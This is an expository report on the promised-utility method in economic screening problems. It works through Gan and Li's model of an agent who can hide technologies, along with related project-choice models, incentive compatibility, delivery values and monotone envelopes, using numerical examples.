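# The promised-utility method in screening: choosing what each type is promised, then how to deliver it

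## Screening problems and what a promised payoff is

In a screening problem, a decision-maker lacks a relevant fact and depends on someone who knows it but has his own interests. An insurer doesn't know how carefully a customer drives, and a shop doesn't know how much a shopper would pay. The decision-maker moves first by announcing terms. If she chooses them well, she learns what she needs to know from the other person's response. Screening belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that works out what rules to set when the people under them know things the rule-maker doesn't.

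The promised-utility method is one way to solve such problems. ("Utility" is the economist's word for a payoff, a number for how much a person likes an outcome.) The rule-maker first decides how well off each possible answer will leave the person who gives it, and then decides what she will do after each answer. In some problems, working in this order reduces a very large search to choosing a single curve.

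### An engineer who can keep designs back

Suppose the head of a firm wants to replace an ageing product, and she has an engineer who knows which replacement designs would work. She could not come up with the designs herself, but she can tell what any design he shows her would cost, how it would sell and how much of his time it would take. So he can't pass off a bad design as a good one, but he can hide a good one from her. He may want to, because the most profitable design is not always the one he would enjoy building.

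She is the *principal*, who sets the rules. He is the *agent*, who has private information and reports to her. His private information, here the set of designs that work, is his *type*, written T. An engineer with two workable designs has a different type from an engineer with one, even if they are otherwise identical.

Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study problems of this kind, where the agent may be an engineer, a manager who knows of business strategies or a civil servant who knows of possible reforms. An agent who conceals an option makes it unavailable to the principal but does not mislead the principal about the value of the remaining options. In the textbook screening problem, the agent instead has private information about his preferences. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, a firm sells a good of quality q at price t, and a customer gets θq −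 t, where θ is his private taste for quality. The firm can make any quality it likes, whatever the customer tells it.

### Rules, commitment and the truth

A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance, that maps every possible report to an outcome. An example is "If you show me one design, we build it; if you show me two, I toss a coin between them."

The principal has to make her promise in advance because the engineer may otherwise hide designs from her. Suppose she makes no promise and picks her favourite from whatever he shows her. He can predict her choice, so if he has two designs and her favourite of the two is worse for him than the first design alone, he shows her only the first. To see the second, she has to promise beforehand not to exploit it fully, and keep that promise once she has seen it. Everything that follows assumes she can do this, which is called *commitment*.

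Even with commitment, the principal has many possible mechanisms to choose from. She could hold several rounds of interviews, ask for a ranking, or let the engineer draw up a shortlist and then veto half of it. The *revelation principle* lets her consider only mechanisms that ask the agent for his type and give him no reason to lie, because for any mechanism, one of these produces the same outcomes. MIT OpenCourseWare credits the principle to several groups of economists working between 1977 and 1981, including Roger Myerson.

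Suppose each type of agent has found his best way of playing some mechanism, however elaborate. The principal can instead ask the agent his type and commit to playing the original mechanism for him, exactly as the type he names would have played it. If he tells the truth, he gets what he got before, and if he lies, he gets what he would have got by copying another type's play. He could already have done that in the original mechanism, and his own play was at least as good, so lying gains him nothing.

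When an agent's type limits what he can report, as the engineer's does, we must check that he could have copied, in the old game, any type he can now pretend to be. Suppose he has designs A, B and C and pretends to have only A and B. If an engineer with A and B would have shown only A in the old game, our engineer could have done the same, since he also has A. More generally, an engineer who has all of another type's designs can show anything that type could have shown, so Gan and Li can use the principle in their setting, and they do.

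The revelation principle assumes very little besides commitment, as Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016) stress in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*. If the two sides can renegotiate after the report, the argument fails because the principal can no longer credibly promise to play the original game on the agent's behalf. The principle doesn't imply that real firms ask people for their types, and they mostly don't. The direct question is a device for finding the best achievable outcome. Once the principal has found it, she can look for a more natural arrangement, such as a quota or a bonus scheme, that produces the same outcome.

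A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when no type gains by misreporting. If U(T) is the payoff that the agent gets after reporting T, the engineer's version of the condition is

U(T) ≥ U(T′) for every T′ that type T could report.

He can hide designs but not invent them, so T′ ranges only over subsets of his own set. But in the pricing problem a customer can claim any taste, so the condition has to hold in both directions.

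### Payoffs as averages

The principal may commit to answering the engineer's report with a *lottery* rather than a single sure outcome, such as building the first design with probability 3/4 and keeping the old product otherwise. If the first design is worth 4 to the engineer and the old product 0, the lottery is worth 3 to him on average. Gan and Li assume that both parties rank lotteries by expected payoff, the probability-weighted average, and from here on "payoff" means that average.

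Lotteries are useful because a design can't be divided. They let the principal give the engineer any average payoff from 0 to 4, when otherwise she could give only 0 or 4. She can also start from any outcome and gradually shift probability towards the one she likes best, which steadily raises her own average payoff.

In other problems, lotteries are unnecessary. Golosov and colleagues show that a planner insuring people who dislike risk can always replace a random payment with a sure one. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of what he consumes, a coin toss between 0 and 100 gives him an average utility of 5, and so does a certain 25. The toss costs the planner 50 on average, while the certain payment costs 25. Sargent and Stachurski (2024) note in *Advanced Dynamic Programming* that economists studying unemployment insurance often allow lotteries to make the mathematics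 easier, then commonly find that the best plan never uses one.

### Promise first, delivery second

A *promised utility* is the expected payoff that the mechanism assigns to the agent after a given report. The *promise schedule* U(T) gives the promised utility for each report. It specifies only how well off the agent ends up, and leaves open what the principal builds, pays or decides.

The method then has two steps:

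1. Choose a promise for each report, so that no type would rather make another type's report.
2. For each report separately, look at everything the principal could do that gives the agent exactly what she promised, and choose whatever is best for her.

The problem can be split this way because the engineer compares reports only by what they earn him. Suppose that, after some report, the principal's plan gives him 3 and her 5, and that another plan open to her gives him 3 and her 6. If she switches, every type still faces the same payoffs as before, so nobody who told the truth now wants to lie, and she is better off by 1. Only the first step involves incentives. The second is an ordinary optimisation, though it can still be hard.

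The split relies on a promise of 3 being worth 3 to whoever makes the report. This holds when designs are hidden, because an engineer who has two designs and shows one gets exactly what an engineer with only that one would get. It fails when tastes are hidden. If a firm offers 4 units of quality for a price of 8, a customer who values each unit at 2 gets a payoff of 0, while a customer who values each unit at 3 gets 4. To keep the second customer from taking the first one's deal, the firm must leave him an extra payoff, his *information rent*.

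### Two engineers

Now suppose the principal knows that one design, a full rebuild, works. The engineer may also have a second design, a kit that works with less effort. So there are two types of engineer, one with only the rebuild and one with both designs.

If only the rebuild is available, the principal most wants to build it, and the engineer enjoys that work and gets a payoff of 4. If the kit is also available, she most wants the kit, which is dull work and gives him a payoff of 2. If he shows her nothing, the old product stays and his payoff is 0.

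Suppose she always picks her favourite of the designs she is shown. An engineer with both designs gets 2 if he shows the kit and 4 if he hides it, so he hides it. She then builds the rebuild for everyone and never learns that a kit existed.

Call the promise after "rebuild only" x and the promise after "rebuild and kit" y. The engineer with both designs can pose as the one with the rebuild alone, so truthful reporting needs y ≥ x. The other engineer cannot produce a kit he doesn't have, so nothing constrains the promises from his side, beyond giving him at least the 0 that he could get by staying silent. (An engineer might also show the kit and hide the rebuild. No honest type would do this, and the principal can discourage it by keeping the old product whenever it happens.)

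So far y could be larger than x, but the best promises for the principal are equal, because she can improve on any pair in which y is larger. If y is above 2, she can move a little probability towards the kit whenever the engineer reports both designs. This lowers his payoff slightly towards 2, and he still reports truthfully as long as y is at least x. She gains because she gets her favourite more often. If y is 2 or less, then x is below 2, well short of 4, and she can gain by moving probability towards the rebuild whenever the engineer reports the rebuild alone. Gan and Li reach the same conclusion for any two types in this position.

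The common amount lies somewhere from 2 to 4. Its exact value depends on how likely the principal thinks it is that a kit exists, and on how much she loses as she moves away from each favourite.

She can promise the same payoff after two different reports and deliver it through different outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount is 3. After "rebuild only" she could deliver it with the lottery above, which gives a three-in-four chance of a rebuild. After "rebuild and kit" she could toss a fair coin between the two designs, or always build the kit and add a perk that the engineer values at 1, if she has one. She picks whichever suits her best. The engineer gains nothing extra by reporting the kit, but the report can be worth a good deal to her because it gives her more ways to keep the same promise.

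An engineer who gets 3 either way has no reason to mention the kit, but incentive compatibility requires only that the engineer not gain by lying. The usual convention is that an indifferent agent tells the truth. A principal who doesn't want to rely on this convention can set y slightly above x, and she can make the resulting loss as small as she likes.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists first used promised payoffs to study long relationships. When an insurer deals with the same person for years and cannot observe his income, the right payment today may depend on everything he has ever reported, a record that keeps growing. Economists replaced that record with one number, the payoff the insurer has promised him from today onward.

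Several papers published between 1987 and 1990 developed this approach. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that an infinitely repeated problem between a principal and an agent reduces to a static one if we keep track of the agent's expected future payoff. Green (1987) studied insurance for people whose incomes nobody else can see, and Thomas and Worrall (1990) studied a single borrower and a single lender. Phelan (1993), in *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment*, reviews the last two papers and states the rule such schemes depend on, that a firm must choose policies that deliver the expected payoff it has promised. The best-known finding from this work is that under the best possible contract, the borrower almost surely falls into poverty in the long run. Myerson (2025) revisits this result in *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment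 or Impoverishment*.

Research on one-shot screening also tracked the agent's payoff type by type. MIT OpenCourseWare traces the central theorem to James Mirrlees's 1971 study of optimal taxation. In that tradition, the principal can't choose the payoffs freely, because how much each type consumes or produces determines the differences between the types' payoffs. In January 2026 Gan and Li applied a promised-utility function to one-shot problems with hidden options, where that link is absent and the principal can choose the promises directly.

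The report starts with the one-shot problem with hidden options. It covers what each type makes possible, the best promise schedule, worked cases, and the effects of changing the principal's beliefs or her fallback. It then turns to pricing, discoveries whose date only the agent knows, repeated relationships in which the promise summarizes the past, and the limits of the method.

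## Listing what each type makes possible and delivering a promise at least cost

The engineer with one or two designs is a special case of a model by Gan and Li, who describe an agent by the *technologies* he can supply. A technology may be a product design, a laboratory test, a policy reform or a bundle of business plans. If the agent hands one over, the principal can use it, often in more than one way.

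The *default set* T₀ contains the technologies the principal has from the start. In the engineer's firm, it contains only the old product. The agent's type T is the default set plus whatever he can add to it. He can hide technologies but not invent them, so he may report any set T′ that contains T₀ and lies inside T. Gan and Li think this assumption suits technologies, which are hard to invent and easy to verify.

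### What a report opens up

Each outcome the principal can bring about with a given set of technologies gives the agent a payoff u and the principal a payoff v. The *choice set* C(T) is the set of all pairs (u, v) available to her after the report T. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the kit is now worth 1 to the engineer instead of 2. The old product then gives the pair (0, 0), the rebuild gives (4, 2) and the kit gives (1, 5).

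If the engineer reports only the rebuild, the principal has two sure outcomes and every lottery between them. Building the rebuild with probability p gives the pair (4p, 2p), so the lotteries fill in the straight line from (0, 0) to (4, 2). If he reports the kit as well, the lotteries fill in the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 2) and (1, 5). This triangle is the *convex hull* of the three points. A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every choice set with lotteries is convex, because the principal can toss a weighted coin between any two pairs she can bring about. Both sides care only about averages, so the coin toss is equivalent to a pair on the line between the two.

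A longer report never shrinks the choice set, since the principal can always ignore a design she doesn't want. In symbols, C(T′) lies inside C(T) whenever T′ lies inside T. In one of Gan and Li's cases, a company board deals with its chief executive. A new business plan can bring a new way to shirk, and the board may then have to pay more to keep him working. Gan and Li therefore let the board forbid any plan he reports, so an extra plan can't harm it.

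The principal commits to one point of C(T′) for every report T′, including reports that no honest agent would make, such as the kit without the rebuild. She wants to maximize the average v under her beliefs about which types are likely. Gan and Li also assume that the possible types are *nested*, meaning that of any two, one has everything the other has.

### When the principal knows the type

Suppose for now that the principal knows what the agent has. A firm that knew a customer's taste for quality could make him the offer it preferred among those he would accept. The head of the engineer's firm is in a weaker position, because even if she is certain the engineer has the kit, she can't build it until he hands it over.

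She can still get nearly everything she wants by promising to treat the engineer as badly as possible if he shows her anything less than the full set. Gan and Li call this the "shoot-the-agent" mechanism, and there is a short proof that she can't improve on it.

Whatever mechanism she uses, the agent can report nothing beyond the default set. She must then choose from C(T₀), and the worst she can do to him there is the *floor*:

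floor = the smallest u among the pairs (u, v) in C(T₀).

So he won't tell the truth for less than the floor, and she can get at most the highest v among the pairs in C(T) that give him at least the floor.

With this threat, she gets exactly this amount. If he reports some T′ short of T, she gives him the lowest payoff in C(T′). Because C(T′) contains C(T₀), that payoff is at most the floor. Hiding part of what he has therefore never gives him more than hiding all of it, which gives him only the floor.

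It remains to find what the agent gets when he tells the truth. If the principal's favourite point in C(T) gives him at least the floor, she picks it. If it gives him less, she has to move away from her favourite until he reaches the floor, and she stops there, because going further only costs her more. His payoff is therefore

u_c(T) = max(floor, the agent's payoff at the principal's favourite point in C(T)).

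Gan and Li call this the *complete-information curve*. They assume for simplicity that the principal has a single favourite point for each type, so the curve has one value at each T.

In the engineer's firm, the default set offers only the old product, so the floor is 0. An engineer with just the rebuild gets 4, because the rebuild is the principal's best option with him. An engineer with both designs gets 1, because she wants the kit. The floor doesn't affect either payoff.

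Suppose the engineer also knows of a rival's product that the firm could license. The licence would be worth 6 to the principal but −1 to the engineer, who would hate the work. If she insisted on it, he would show her nothing and get 0. The best she can do is toss a fair coin between the licence and the kit, which gives him 0 and her 5.5 on average.

She would do better if the default were worse for him. If she could move him to a maintenance job worth −2 to him, the floor would drop to −2 and she could have the licence for certain. The job's cost to the firm doesn't matter, because an engineer who tells the truth never ends up in it. But the threat is hard to believe, because if he did hold something back, she would have to give up a good rebuild to punish him, and only her commitment would make her do it.

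The fall from 4 to 1 as the engineer gains a second design causes no difficulty if the principal knows his type. If she doesn't, she can't simply pay each type the amount on the curve, because the engineer will report truthfully only if the promises never fall as the type rises.

### Splitting off the delivery

A principal who doesn't know the type has to choose a promise U(T) for each report and an outcome that keeps it. The *delivery value* measures how well she can do at the second task:

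V(T, u) = the largest v such that (u, v) is in C(T).

It is the most she can get from the report T while giving the agent exactly u. Gan and Li's first lemma is that she loses nothing by always delivering promises this way.

The proof generalizes the earlier swap of a plan worth 5 to the principal for one worth 6. Take any mechanism under which every type tells the truth, and replace the outcome after each report T with one that still gives the agent U(T) but gives the principal V(T, U(T)). Such an outcome exists because the old one was in C(T) and gave him U(T). Her payoff after each report is at least as high as before, and he still tells the truth because no promise has changed.

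The improvement holds for each report separately, so it doesn't depend on how likely the principal thinks each type is. The proof also doesn't use nesting or lotteries.

How much there is to gain depends on the shape of the choice set. Suppose the principal has promised the engineer 2, and he has shown her both designs. If she tosses a fair coin between the old product and the rebuild, he gets 2 on average and she gets 1. If she instead builds the kit with probability 2/3 and the rebuild with probability 1/3, he still gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 on average, but she gets 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.

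No other plan gives her more than 4. The two payoffs add up to 0 under the old product and to 6 under either design, so their average sum can't exceed 6 in any lottery. If he gets 2, she therefore gets at most 4. The same calculation for other promises gives these values.

| Promise to the engineer | Her best payoff, rebuild only | Her best payoff, rebuild and kit | How she keeps the promise with both designs |
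|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Old product |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | Kit |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Kit 2/3, rebuild 1/3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | Kit 1/3, rebuild 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Rebuild |

The report of a kit is worth 4.5 to the principal when the promise is 1, and nothing when the promise is 4, because only the rebuild can give the engineer 4. Its value is never negative, because every way of keeping the promise without the kit is still available with it.

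With both designs, her payoff rises by 5 for each extra unit of promise up to 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit. A curve like this, whose slope never increases, is *concave*. V is always concave in the promise when lotteries are available. Given any two promises, the principal can toss a coin between her best ways of keeping each. This keeps the average promise and gives her the average of her two payoffs. Her best way of keeping the average promise must do at least as well, so the curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points.

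V peaks at the promise that the principal's favourite point gives the agent. If that promise is at least the floor, it is u_c(T). If it is below the floor, V is already falling at the floor, and u_c(T) is the floor. In both cases, among promises above the floor, V rises until the promise reaches u_c(T) and falls after that. So when the principal has to depart from u_c(T) to keep reports truthful, moving back towards it never hurts her. Gan and Li's solution for the best promise schedule relies on this property.

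### Computing the delivery value

When the principal has a finite list of options, V comes from a *linear programme*, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let option i pay the pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) and let pᵢ be its probability. She chooses the probabilities to

maximise Σ pᵢvᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢuᵢ = u, Σ pᵢ = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, use essentially this programme to deliver promises in a model where a division of a firm proposes projects to headquarters. They point out that the best lottery needs no more than two projects. If we plot every option with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, V is the height of a string stretched over the top of the points. Each point on the string is either an option or lies on a straight line between two options, so two are enough however many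 are available.

Sometimes the principal can't pick the outcome directly because part of it depends on what the agent does afterwards, as when an executive can shirk unseen. V then comes from a contract problem in which she looks for the cheapest pay scheme that makes the agent willing to do what she wants and gives him exactly the promised payoff.

QuantEcon's *Repeated Moral Hazard*, a computing lecture based on a 1991 paper by Phelan and Townsend, solves a problem of this type numerically. A worker chooses an effort level a of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and output is either 1 or 2. The probability that output is 2 is 0.1 when a = 0 and 0.75 when a = 0.6. If the worker consumes c, his payoff is 2√c + 2√(1 − a), and the planner keeps output minus c.

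Suppose the planner has promised the worker a utility of 2. The planner can keep the promise by letting him idle and giving him nothing, which leaves the planner with an average output of 1.1. If the planner can dictate effort, it does better by requiring effort of 0.6 and giving him about 0.135 units of consumption, which leaves about 1.6. This plan fails when effort is hidden, because the worker would get the same consumption whatever the output and so would do nothing. The planner then has to give him more after high output than after low output, which adds constraints.

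The lecture handles them by letting the planner choose a probability for every combination of effort, output and consumption. With 4 effort levels, 2 output levels and 81 consumption levels, there are 648 unknowns. The requirements that the worker prefer the recommended effort and that he get his promised payoff are both linear in these probabilities, so the problem with hidden effort is still a linear programme, only a larger one. The lecture solves it for 100 promises between 1 and 5. The planner's best payoff is lower when effort is hidden, and the planner never asks for an effort of 0.6.

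The lecture uses lotteries because, without them, incentive constraints can make a problem non-convex and therefore much harder to solve.

### Without lotteries

If lotteries are banned, the principal can still choose a promise first and then how to deliver it, but much else fails. She can promise the engineer only 0, 1 or 4 when both designs are available, and only 0 or 4 with the rebuild alone.

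That costs her money. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the kit exists. If she promises 4 after "rebuild only", she must also promise 4 after "rebuild and kit", so she always chooses the rebuild and gets 2. Her only other choice is to promise 0 after "rebuild only". She then keeps the old product after that report and builds the kit whenever he shows it, for an average of 2.5. A lottery would let her promise 1 after both reports. She would still build the kit whenever he showed it, and she would choose the rebuild a quarter of the time when he had only that, for an average of 2.75.

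The formula for the complete-information curve also fails if the principal can't randomize. When the licence was worth −1 to the engineer, she met the floor of 0 with a coin toss. Without the coin toss, her best choice among the outcomes he would accept is the kit, which gives him 1, more than either number in the formula.

V is also no longer concave. Suppose the designs also include a patch to the old product, worth 2 to the engineer and 1 to her. Without lotteries, a promise of 1 then leaves her 5, a promise of 2 leaves her 1, and a promise of 4 leaves her 2. Moving the promise from 4 to 2, back towards her favourite, now makes her worse off.

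Lotteries may not be a reasonable assumption. Armstrong and Vickers, whose work on project choice predates Gan and Li's, left them out. In their 2008 working paper, *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, they explain that it is hard to imagine anyone committing to a random rule in practice. They also note that randomising can't help if the agent keeps his other projects after a rejection and can then propose the next one.

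Approving some proposals at random can help the principal when a rejection is final. In one example, an agent has exactly two projects, each equally likely to be worth 0.5 to him and 1 to the principal, or 0.9 to him and 0.1 to her. If she approves everything, he proposes the kind she prefers only when he has nothing else, and she gets 0.325 on average. If she bans the other kind, she gets 0.75. If she approves the other kind half the time, he expects 0.45 from proposing it, which is less than the 0.5 he gets from the kind she prefers, so he still proposes her preferred kind whenever he has one. When he doesn't, she gets 0.1 half the time, which raises her average to 0.7625.

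Guo and Shmaya are more optimistic about random rules. They draw on a survey by Ross (1986), who studied how twelve large manufacturers approve discretionary projects and described the process through a hypothetical employee. The employee knows several overlapping ways to cut the energy costs of a heater but can propose only one. Division headquarters decides on projects under $1 million, while a corporate committee decides on those from $1 million to $10 million. He has noticed that managers seldom give cost-cutting projects the enthusiastic support the committee expects, so he proposes a small one. The odds of approval differ from project to project, and employees learn them by watching what happens to other people's proposals. This is fairly thin evidence, since it comes from one stylised example, but it shows how a firm could vary the chances of approval without a formal lottery.

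### Approving projects one at a time, or several together

The literature on project choice began with problems that have no delivery step. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), the principal announces which projects she will allow, and the agent carries out whichever allowed project he likes best. She can check the project he picks, but she never sees the ones he passed over. The motivating case was merger control, where a firm chooses which merger to propose and will favour the most profitable one even if another would benefit consumers more.

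Under the best rule, the principal allows a project worth u to the agent only if its value to her is at least a cutoff r(u). If the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, she should turn down some that would benefit her. Raising the cutoff a little above zero loses only projects she hardly values, and it sometimes leads the agent to choose one she values much more. This gain is larger when u is high, because the agent then has more alternatives worth less than u to him, so the cutoff rises with u if she puts no weight on his payoff.

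The 2008 working paper solves a case in which the agent's payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the principal's are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of four projects, a project worth u to the agent must be worth at least r(u) = u/(1 + u) to the principal. This minimum is 0.2 for a project worth 0.25 to the agent and 0.5 for a project worth 1 to him.

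The agent in these models proposes a single project, and the principal says yes or no. She could sometimes do much better if she could inspect a whole list. Armstrong and Vickers observe that a principal who knew the agent had exactly two projects could demand to see both and then choose her favourite. Gan and Li's principal uses the same threat when she knows the type. But a principal would rarely know the number of projects, and a firm with only one real merger could invent a second that was slightly worse for everybody. Gan and Li rule out this sort of padding by assuming that the agent can't invent technologies.

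Guo and Shmaya allow the agent to propose several projects. Their principal has no beliefs about which projects are likely, so she can't maximise her expected payoff. Instead, she tries to minimise her largest possible *regret*, the gap between her payoff from the best project the agent has and the payoff she gets. They argue that this fits a principal facing a kind of decision for the first time.

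Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a project is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal. If she always approves it, he will propose it even when he also has a project worth 0 to him and 1 to her, and her regret is 1/2. If she always rejects it, her regret is 1/2 whenever he has no other project. No rule without lotteries can guarantee her a regret below 1/2, even if he can propose several projects.

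If he can propose several projects and she can use lotteries, she can cut her worst-case regret to 1/4. When he proposes the 1/2 project alone, she approves it with probability 1/2 and otherwise rejects it. When he proposes both, she picks between them with a fair coin. In both cases his expected payoff is 1/2 and her regret is 1/4, so he has no reason to hide her favourite. She promises him the same payoff each time but delivers it through a different lottery.

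Under the general rule, if the agent proposes a single project worth u to him and v to the principal, she promises him the full u when v is at least 3/4, and u/(4(1 − v)) when v is lower. If he proposes several, she promises him the highest of these amounts and uses the linear programme to choose the lottery that delivers it. That lottery need not include the project that set the promise. Proposing two projects, the one that sets his promise and the one she likes best, is enough to hold the worst case at 1/4.

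Guo and Shmaya also separate two kinds of commitment that this scheme needs. The principal must sometimes reject everything the agent has proposed, and she must sometimes carry out a worse project when he has also proposed a better one. The second commitment may be harder to keep. Without it, a list of proposals helps her no more than a single proposal of her favourite, and the guarantee goes back to 1/2.

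Gan and Li, by contrast, let the principal do much more with a report than approve or reject it. They also keep the usual aim of a high average payoff, which Guo and Shmaya gave up partly because averages over arbitrary collections of projects are so hard to work with. In exchange, Gan and Li allow a narrower range of types. Under nesting, the principal can't face both an engineer who has only the rebuild and an engineer who has only the kit, although a real firm might well employ one of each.

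## Which promises keep reports truthful and can be kept

The delivery value is what the principal can get while keeping a given promise. She can't just pick the best promise for each report, because the engineer compares the promises before he decides what to show her. Some schedules of promises would tempt him to hide designs, and others would commit her to payoffs that no available design can produce.

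### Promises that never fall

Gan and Li prove that, with nested types, a promise schedule is incentive compatible exactly when two conditions hold:

1. U(T) never falls as T grows.
2. U(T₀), the promise to an agent who shows nothing, is at least the floor.

Suppose first that the schedule is incentive compatible, and take two types, T′ contained in T. Type T can hide whatever T′ lacks and report T′. The principal would then choose from C(T′) as she committed to, giving the agent U(T′). Since he reports truthfully, U(T) must be at least U(T′). The second condition holds because a principal who sees nothing new must choose from C(T₀), where every outcome gives the agent at least the floor.

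Now suppose both conditions hold. The agent can't claim technologies he doesn't have, so he can pose only as a smaller type. Doing so gets him a promise no higher than his own, so he has no reason to misreport.

The argument requires that a liar who reports T′ collect exactly U(T′). It isn't enough that types can lie in only one direction. *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) studies a producer who can exaggerate his costs but can't understate them. Suppose one producer has a cost of 2 per unit and another has a cost of 3, and the buyer pays the second 30 for 10 units. The second producer earns nothing, but the first would earn 10 by claiming a cost of 3. A schedule that promises 0 to both never falls, yet the first producer would lie. He needs an information rent of at least 10 to report truthfully.

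### Reports that no honest agent would make

The proof also has to cover reports that match no type. If every engineer has the rebuild, no truthful engineer would report the kit alone, but one with both designs could. Gan and Li have the principal answer any such report with the lowest payoff in that report's choice set. Like the threat she uses when she knows the type, that payoff is never above the floor, so no type gains from making such a report.

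The principal can be less harsh after an unexpected report. Only types that contain the report can make it, so she can promise anything up to the smallest promise among those types without tempting any of them to misreport. In the engineer's firm, with an even chance that the kit exists, the best plan promises the engineer 1 whether he reports the rebuild alone or both designs. The principal can also promise 1 after "kit only", and keep that promise by building the kit.

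If she is right that every engineer has the rebuild, she will never hear this report, so the promise does not lower her payoff. If an engineer has only the kit, she gets 5, whereas under the harsh rule she would keep the old product and get 0.

Harsh punishments have the same weakness in a related problem that Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) analyse in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*. A chief executive is deciding how many people to dismiss from a division, and she will rely on staff evaluations that the division's manager designs. If she knows exactly which evaluations he can run and what he wants, she can demand the most useful one and punish him for offering anything else. If she is mistaken, she may demand an evaluation he can't run and then punish him even though he has done his best. The paper shows that her losses can be large.

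### Promises the principal can deliver

After a report T, the principal can deliver any payoff from the smallest u in C(T) to the largest, and none outside that range. She can bring about the outcome at each end, and lotteries between the two give every payoff in between.

The principal can deliver a wider range of utilities when the agent shows more. In the engineer's firm, she can deliver only 0 with the old product alone. If the engineer shows the kit, she can deliver anything from 0 to 1. If he adds the rebuild, the top of the range rises to 4, and if he adds the licence, which he would hate, the bottom drops to −1.

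Some truthful schedules can't be kept. Suppose the possible types are these four collections of designs, and the principal promises 2 to anyone who shows her a design. The promise never falls as an engineer shows more designs, so nobody has a reason to hide one. But nothing the principal could do with the kit gives an engineer who has only that design more than 1.

Limits like these usually make an optimisation problem much harder to solve. The standard technique attaches a *multiplier* to each limit, which measures how much the principal would gain if the limit were loosened slightly. The multiplier is zero wherever the limit leaves some slack, but nobody knows in advance where that will be. Gan and Li complain that multipliers make it hard to see the economic reasons for a solution and to derive general predictions. In their problem, however, the principal can ignore the limits on delivery,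 because there is always a best schedule that satisfies them even when they aren't imposed.

### A band around the complete-information curve

If the principal knew the type, she would promise u_c(T). If the curve u_c never falls, she can promise the same amounts without knowing the type. If it falls anywhere, she has to depart from it, and the following construction limits how far.

Take five nested types whose complete-information payoffs are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5, in order from the fewest technologies to the most. Reading from the left, record the highest value so far:

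upper limit at T = the largest u_c(T′) among types T′ up to and including T.

This *running maximum* gives 1, 4, 4, 4, 5. It is the lowest schedule that never falls and never drops below the curve, because any such schedule must stay at or above each value it has already passed. Reading from the right, record the lowest value so far:

lower limit at T = the smallest u_c(T′) among types T′ from T upwards.

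This *running minimum* is 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, the highest schedule that never falls and stays at or below the curve. The band between the two is the *monotone envelope*.

Gan and Li show that the principal loses nothing by keeping her whole schedule inside the band. She takes any truthful schedule she can deliver, lowers every promise above the band to its upper limit, and raises every promise below the band to its lower limit. This is called *clamping*.

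| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-information curve | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Lower limit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A truthful schedule | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The same schedule, clamped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The clamped schedule still never falls. If type T′ is contained in type T, the original promise and the upper limit are both no larger at T′ than at T, so the smaller of the two is also no larger at T′. The lower limit is no larger at T′ either, so raising the promise to the lower limit where needed preserves the order.

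The principal also does at least as well with every type. The upper limit is never below u_c(T), so lowering a promise to that limit moves it towards u_c(T) without passing it. Raising a promise to the lower limit also moves it towards u_c(T). The original schedule was truthful, so all its promises were at or above the floor. In that range, her delivery value rises up to u_c(T) and falls afterwards, so neither change makes her worse off.

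Suppose that she loses the square of the distance between each promise and the curve. Her total loss across the five types is 1 + 9 + 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 13.5 under the truthful schedule in the table and 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 after clamping. She does better on four types and equally well on the third, so she prefers the clamped schedule however common she thinks each type is. It need not be her best schedule, since clamping only removes promises that she has no reason to make.

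She can also deliver every promise inside the band. The upper limit at T equals u_c(T′) for some type T′ no larger than T, and an outcome in C(T′) that gives the agent this payoff is also in C(T). The curve never falls below the floor, so neither does the lower limit, and she can impose the floor after any report by using her default options. Lotteries between the floor and the upper limit therefore deliver every promise in the band.

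The earlier promise of 2 to anyone who shows a design illustrates this. The curve is 0 for the type with only the old product, 1 for the type that also has the kit, 1 for the type that has the rebuild as well, and 0 for the type with all three new designs. The last value is 0 because the principal's favourite is the licence, which the engineer will accept only if she mixes it with the kit. The upper limit for the same types is 0, 1, 1, 1, so the promise of 2, which she couldn't keep, is outside the band.

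The restrictions on delivery are gone and the lower limit ensures that the floor is met, so she only has to keep her schedule within the band and never let it fall. In the example with five types, the limits coincide at types 1 and 5, so she promises 1 to type 1 and 5 to type 5. She then chooses the promises to the other three types, all between 2 and 4.

When there are infinitely many types, it isn't obvious that a best schedule exists, since she might be able to keep improving without reaching a maximum. Gan and Li take a sequence of schedules in the band whose payoffs to her approach the highest attainable level. Because the schedules are bounded and never fall, some subsequence converges at every type, by Helly's selection theorem. The limit also stays in the band and never falls. Because each choice set includes its boundary, her payoff can't drop suddenly in the limit, so the limit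 is a best schedule.

### When neither type has everything the other has

Nesting rules out a firm that might employ an engineer with only design A, one with only design B, or one with both. Neither of the first two can pose as the other, so truthful reporting doesn't restrict how their promises compare. The third can pose as either, so he must be promised at least as much as each of them.

The rule is still that the promise never falls as the set grows, but it applies only when one type's set contains the other's. Guo and Shmaya state this rule for arbitrary finite sets of projects. It permits some odd mechanisms. In one of their examples, the principal rejects any project proposed on its own, but carries out the agent's favourite if he proposes two or more. Proposing more never lowers the agent's payoff, so he proposes everything.

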